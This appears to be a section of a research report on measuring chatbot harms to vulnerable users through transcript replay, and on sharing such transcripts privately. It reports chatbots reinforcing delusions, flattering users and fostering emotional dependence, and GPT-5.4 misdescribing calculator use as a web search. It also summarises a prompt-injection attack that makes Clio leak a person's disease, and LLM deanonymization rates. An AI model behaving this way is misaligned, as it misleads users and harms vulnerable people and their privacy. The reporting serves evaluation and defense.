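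Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without the instructions that Claude receives on its website. Those instructions can greatly affect Claude's replies. In its later safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that some replies on suicide and self-harm had become worse, and largely fixed the problem by changing the website's instructions. Replays that leave out those instructions test the model itself, but may not show how it would respond to people using the website.

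### How OpenAI forecasts misbehavior

OpenAI uses replay to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT conversations, removed the original replies and had the new model write its own. Because they did not choose conversations for bad replies, regression to the mean should not distort the results. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

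They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations between four successive models and users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts after its release but before looking at the real rates. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the three categories closest to the harms in incident transcripts.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
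|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

OpenAI's forecasts would have been more accurate in all three categories if it had assumed no change from GPT-5.2. It predicted that the rates for delusions and emotional dependence would fall, but both rose. Chance may explain the error for delusions, because a rate of 3.1 per 100,000 means only about six bad replies in a sample of 200,000. Chance is unlikely to explain the error for emotional dependence, where the actual rate was three times the forecast.

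OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports better results for the method, with the typical forecast off by a factor of 1.5. For types of disallowed content whose real rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's tests based on deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming no change.

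Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Because the model is the same and nobody selected the conversations for bad replies, any difference must come from the test conditions or from chance. *DelusionEval* lacks this kind of check. The test conditions caused most of the largest errors. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for this behavior was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Without errors from the test conditions, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

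This strengthens the case that GPT-4o scored better in *DelusionEval* partly because parts of the original product were missing. Those parts may matter less for a chat about past lives than for a task that uses a web browser, but nobody has measured this.

OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviors that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, because its samples are too small. Replaying a random sample would therefore be unlikely to find the rarest and most severe failures. *DelusionEval* includes such failures because its researchers looked for them, but it can't show how often they occur.

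OpenAI has continued to use random samples of real conversations. It used them to estimate GPT-5.5's rates of disallowed content, in addition to testing the model on its usual difficult prompts, and its safety report on GPT-5.6 has a section on such forecasts. Results from real use can still differ from test results. Before releasing GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in trials with live users. Its offline tests had given different results, and OpenAI said it would investigate why.

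### Replay by outsiders and replay with agents

Researchers outside AI companies can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This could be useful for studying common problems, but if about five replies in 100,000 reinforce delusions, the replay would contain only about five examples.

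Agent transcripts are harder to replay because agents' actions can change the systems they work on. If a transcript shows an agent deleting a file, researchers can't let an unreleased model repeat the task on a live system, but the model can't continue realistically without working tools. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents. At first, a model that compared real and simulated records labeled the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator also had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Few public reports of agent incidents include this much information, so outsiders could seldom replay them this well.

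### Replay and simulation compared

The table shows the most comparable rankings from the two methods. The last row uses different versions of the models, so it compares only model families.

| | Transcript replay | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Every earlier message from both sides | The scenario, and either the user's script or the user's personality |
| Can vary | The model, its instructions and the length of the history | Also the user's age, beliefs and distress, and the course of the conversation |
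| User's response to a new reply | None | Possible if a language model plays the user |
| Harms it can cover | Those in the available transcripts | Any that a tester can describe |
| Suicide and self-harm (Anthropic) | Opus 4.5 best, then Sonnet 4.5, then Opus 4.1 | Same order in multi-turn scenarios |
| Sycophancy (Anthropic) | Haiku 4.5 best, Opus 4.5 worst of three | All three far better than Opus 4.1 |
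| Delusions | GPT-5.4 safer than Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o; Grok 4.20 worst | GPT-5.2 safest, then Claude Opus 4.5; GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro far behind; Grok 4.1 Fast worst |

The two methods largely agree on delusions. Some agreement is unsurprising, because the simulated results in that row come from the test with Lee, in which each model also had to continue a conversation written by another model. Grok 4.6 did much better in ImpactBench, which starts each conversation afresh. This may mean that Grok models are better at starting a conversation safely than at correcting one that has already gone wrong, or it may only reflect the newer version.

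The sycophancy results suggest that avoiding flattery and stopping it are separate abilities. Anthropic's simulated audits mostly measure whether a model starts to flatter, and its replays measure whether a model stops. Opus 4.5 did very well in the audits and had the lowest score in the replays, although the replay score is hard to interpret because the conversations were unfiltered. A company that replaces the model behind a chatbot needs both results, because some users will start new conversations and others will continue old ones.

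## Sharing transcripts without exposing the people in them

Outsiders can repeat or extend a replay test only if someone shares the transcripts. But a transcript that shows how a person became deluded or suicidal also reveals a lot about who that person is.

De-identification means removing or replacing details that could reveal someone's identity. It is easiest on a form, where the name and date of birth have their own boxes. In a chat log, identifying details can appear anywhere and often aren't names. If a user mentions that a sister's bakery flooded in the week of a thesis defense, a neighbor may be able to identify the user from that alone.

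Longer transcripts are more likely to expose someone. If the cleaning process misses one identifying detail in every 1,000 messages, a 20-message excerpt has about a 2% chance of containing a missed detail. A log of 20,600 messages, the average among the 19 Stanford donors, would contain about 20.

The logs also describe people who never used the chatbot. Ms. A, the patient whose psychiatrists read her chat logs, gave ChatGPT details about her dead brother. Other users write about spouses, employers and therapists. Anyone who recognizes one of these people can use that to identify the user.

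Press coverage can also expose people, because some of the Stanford donors had already given their logs to reporters. If a newspaper has printed one sentence from a log, a reader who finds that sentence in a research dataset can attach a name to the rest of the log. The delusion itself may be recognizable too. Researchers can't disguise a man's claim to have overturned a particular branch of mathematics without losing much of what they wanted to study.

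### How well language models identify people

Several recent tests use interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li tried to identify 24 scientists from the interviews by matching the projects they described to published papers, and succeeded with six. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues identified nine of 33 and made two other guesses that appeared to be wrong.

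Lermen and colleagues also studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to stay anonymous, so the 67% probably overstates the risk for more careful users.

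In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify all 1,250 interviewees and found 43 matches (3.4%) they could verify. Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, so Wen and Li also built 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with public profiles. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of these. The interviewee's side of each conversation averaged only about 800 words.

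It's unclear which of these rates is closer to the risk for incident transcripts. Someone with no public profile is harder to identify than a published scientist. But a donated log can be thousands of times longer than 800 words, and its author may have been in the news or in court.

The usual protection is software, such as Microsoft's free tool Presidio, that finds and masks names, places and dates. Wen and Li applied Presidio to 143 synthetic interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The remaining clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a span of years.

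Rewriting identifying passages works better than using Presidio. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested both on 53 of the real interviews that a model had been able to identify. Three different attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of them after Presidio, but between zero and seven after AURA, the paper's own method. AURA has a model with web search list the details that could identify the person, replaces those passages with vaguer ones, and chooses the version that reveals least. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the connections between people's backgrounds and their answers that an analyst would want.

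The lost quarter could matter more for incident transcripts than for interviews about work. Suppose a man writes that the license plates on his street add up to his date of birth, and the software changes this to "some numbers seemed meaningful." The delusion now looks milder, and a model that answers the new message well might fail on the original.

Wrong guesses are dangerous too. When a model chose the wrong person even though the right one appeared in the search results, it usually named a specific stranger. With an incident transcript, that mistake could publicly link an uninvolved person to a record of psychosis.

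### How the Stanford team prepared its logs

For *DelusionEval*, the replay test built from the Stanford logs, the researchers first ran all the transcripts through Presidio and replaced what it found with invented details from the program Faker. If Presidio misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones, whereas it would stand out among blanks. Eight members of the team then read the candidate excerpts and removed identifying details that the software had missed.

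They limited the excerpts to 20 messages partly because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones. The excerpts average about 2,600 words, so the 589 distinct ones contain roughly 1.5 million words and would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the other messages are about as long, the full logs contain some 55 million words and would take nearly 3,700 hours. Even then, a reader might miss that a detail in message 300 and another in message 9,000 together point to one person.

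The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, shows that Stanford shares these excerpts only with people who accept its *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026), dated August 4. *DelusionEval* is inconsistent about access, stating in one place that the data are available on Hugging Face and in another that the team is releasing its code but not its data. The release has 725 excerpts and 18 codes, compared with 677 and 16 in the paper, so a new model's overall score on the whole release isn't directly comparable with the published scores.

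### Full text, excerpts or labels

The fullest way to share transcripts is to let approved researchers read the complete text in a secure room. They work on a computer without internet access, and staff check any results before the researchers take them out. This allows almost any analysis, including labeling transcripts with new categories, tracing how a belief grows over months, and checking the LLM judge for bias.

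The risk of identification remains even without internet access. In Wen and Li's tests, three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% of the synthetic interviews using only what they had learned in training. A secure room also makes replay harder, because most leading commercial models run only on their developers' or cloud providers' computers. The holder of the transcripts could instead run the tests for outsiders and send back only the scores. Wen and Li are designing a service like this for their interviews, and Stanford could offer one for the longer histories it does not release.

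Researchers can reveal less by sharing excerpts under a data use agreement, which is a contract about what recipients may do with the data. Stanford's agreement allows only non-commercial research. Recipients may not try to identify anyone, combine the data with other sources in ways that make identification more likely, or use it for advertising, insurance, hiring or police profiling. They must also report leaks, and destroy their copies if Stanford ends their access.

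Researchers with the excerpts can replay them to new models, check the labels and try out new codes, but they can't follow a person's belief over several weeks. The published list of data fields also doesn't include a participant number. This makes it harder to connect one person's excerpts, but it prevents outsiders from calculating margins of error that account for how few people wrote the excerpts.

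The agreement bars recipients from passing the data to any third party, which may rule out replay tests on commercial models. Those tests usually require sending the messages to the company that runs the model, and the agreement doesn't specify whether this is allowed. Stanford can demand that recipients delete a file, but they may still remember names from it, so the agreement's protections also depend on their honesty.

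Labels without text reveal much less. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which modeled how users and chatbots influence each other, promises to release a yes-or-no label for each message upon publication, but not the text, timestamps or original identifiers. Outsiders could then refit the model or change its assumptions, such as how quickly influence fades, but they could not check whether a label is correct or look for a behavior that nobody has coded.

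Even labels may not be completely anonymous. If the release preserves the number and order of messages in each conversation, the company that holds the original logs could probably match the labels to them. The company already has the text, but it would learn which of its customers had joined the study, and some of them may be suing it.

### Clio and the summaries that followed

A company can also publish summaries of large groups of conversations. Anthropic introduced a system for this, Clio, in 2024. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its main steps:

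1. A small language model summarizes what the user wanted in each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description of each remaining group.
4. Another model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and those graded 3 or higher pass.

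Summaries like these can reveal common uses that nobody thought to look for. They can't show the order of events in one conversation, and discarding small groups can remove the rarest harms. If only 30 conversations in a sample contained a new kind of delusion, they would disappear from the summaries or end up in a broader group, such as "spiritual questions."

Clio's protections also depend on language models following instructions, and Annamalai and colleagues found a way to bypass them. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker submits fake conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together. The fakes contain hidden instructions for the summarizing model to reveal the target's details. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker sends 49 fakes, so Clio keeps the group only if the target's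 conversation is in it.

The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. It extracted the disease in up to 65% of cases, and its confident answers were almost always right. It succeeded on fewer conversations when the dataset was larger.

In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from it. Annamalai and colleagues say Anthropic reported that outside auditors could not re-identify any users, but they object that the audit did not consider attackers who plant conversations, and that outside researchers will know which topics a study covers and therefore what to plant. The criticism of the audit is fair, but the attack still requires the target's conversation to be in the sample, which an outsider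 can rarely arrange. The risk is greatest for someone whose relative, opponent in court or former partner already knows part of the story. *CanaryBench* (2026) also tests for leaks in such summaries.

### Differential privacy and groups of 19

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. An analysis has this property if adding or removing any one record would barely change the probability of any result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E:

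Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

M is the analysis, including the random noise it adds. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, which is zero in the following examples. If each record represents one person and ε is 0.1, adding or removing a person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11.

Suppose a dataset includes 19 people who had the same rare kind of delusional spiral, and we remove them one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all 19 changes it by a factor of at most e^(19ε). When ε is small enough, this factor is fairly close to 1, and the results look much the same with or without those 19 people in the dataset.

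The table shows what this means for an analyst who wants to detect the group and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The last column gives the standard deviation of the noise that the usual method, the Laplace mechanism, would add to a published count.

| ε | Largest change from one person | Largest change from 19 people | Chance of detecting the 19 | Noise in a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | × 1.05 | × 2.6 | At most 13% | 28 |
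| 0.1 | × 1.11 | × 6.7 | At most 33% | 14 |
| 1 | × 2.7 | × 180 million | No useful limit | 1.4 |

With ε at 1, a single count of 19 would be easy to read, though each person would have weaker protection. But each published number adds to the total privacy loss. If researchers published a count for each of Moore and colleagues' 28 codes and kept the total ε at 1, each count would get an ε of 1/28 and noise of about 40, roughly twice the size of a group of 19.

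The same noise is negligible for large groups. An error of 14, or even 40, would barely change OpenAI's estimate that about 560,000 weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Differential privacy therefore suits company-wide rates much better than studies of a few severe cases.

Urania applies this method to summaries like Clio's. It adds noise to the grouping and to the size of each group, and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Another model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation. Planted conversations can't break the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee holds whatever the other records contain. But Urania could not reveal a new failure, such as ChatGPT's false promises to escalate Allan Brooks's case, unless the list already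 included suitable keywords.

Urania's guarantee also applies to single conversations rather than to people. The Stanford donors averaged about 250 conversations each. For someone with that many, the guarantee weakens to a factor of e^(250ε), which is useless even if ε is 0.1.

### Consent from the dead, the ill and people who never typed

Moore and colleagues received logs from users and from family members. One user died by suicide, so someone else presumably decided to share that log. Relatives may want to prevent other deaths, but the person who died may have told the chatbot what they were hiding from those relatives, as Sophie Rottenberg did. A relative could leave out the most private conversations, but researchers would then see only what the relative chose to share.

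Living donors may also change their minds. Two of the 19 users felt a need to tell the media, scientists or other authorities about their delusional discoveries. Someone in that state might donate a log to spread the discovery and regret it after recovering. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking for consent again some months later.

Researchers couldn't ask permission from everyone mentioned in 391,562 messages, but they can at least remove details about third parties, even when the donor doesn't mind sharing them. Stanford's ban on linking the data to other sources covers any individual, so it protects both the donor and a spouse named in a log.

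Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends that companies obtain specific, revocable consent for any non-essential use of people's data, and ask again if that use expands. Revoking consent is harder once other people have copies. Stanford could delete a donor's excerpts from its own site, but the agreement does not explicitly require recipients to delete one person's messages on request. Stanford can update the terms to add this requirement. Deleting one person's messages would have a modest effect on the research, since leaving out any one user did not reverse *DelusionEval*'s main comparisons.

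Sharing also burdens the people who read the logs. The eight reviewers read excerpts chosen as clear examples of the behaviors under study, including encouragement of self-harm and violence. The ethics statements for the three Stanford studies describe review board approval, and two mention researchers' training, but none describes support for readers. Reviewing transcripts by hand protects donors but exposes staff to more distressing text, so for a larger release, staff would need access to counseling and limits on how much they read each day.

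### Who controls access

AI companies hold almost all the logs and decide which outsiders may study them. Researchers control only the transcripts people donate to them. Courts can override a company's choice, and have done so on a large scale in a copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Until this requirement ended that September, many chats that users deleted were not erased. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers suing it 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

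The users had not agreed to this. Because models are so good at identifying people from masked text, the users' privacy depends more on the court's limits on who can read the logs than on the removal of names. Those limits also prevent safety researchers from using the 20 million conversations. Sealing the transcripts in the Raine case involves a similar trade-off between privacy and outside scrutiny.

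### Should companies share harmful and borderline cases?

Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymized records of harmful episodes and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. The borderline cases would supply some of the comparison group that donated logs lack. The Center for Humane Technology also argues for wider access because people who are eager to share their transcripts may not be typical, and because checking whether simulated users behave like real ones would take a very large set of real conversations.

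The strongest objection concerns consent. People in borderline cases have not reported any harm, and many would not know that a company had flagged them. A classifier would have to find them, and for rare conditions most of its flags may be false alarms. The repository could therefore fill with intimate conversations from people who were never at risk. *The Dynamics of Delusion* also warns that someone could use similar methods to profile vulnerable users or to keep them engaged in harmful conversations.

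Companies also have reason to resist sharing transcripts, because each borderline case they file could become evidence in a lawsuit that they knew about a danger. Users might confide less in a chatbot if they knew that outsiders could read their most distressed conversations. Some would then avoid bad replies, but others would miss replies that would have helped them.

Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *JMIR Mental Health*, call for a clinical system in which patients agree to donate transcripts and researchers link these to later health outcomes. This would avoid much of the consent problem and show what happened after the chat ended, but it would mostly reach people already in treatment and include few of the heavy users who stay well.

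The two proposals could complement each other. Clinics could collect full transcripts from patients who agree. Companies could keep borderline conversations on their own systems, apply outside researchers' codes to them and share only the counts. Independent auditors would need to check a random sample of the labels, because otherwise the public would again have to trust a company's account of its own product.
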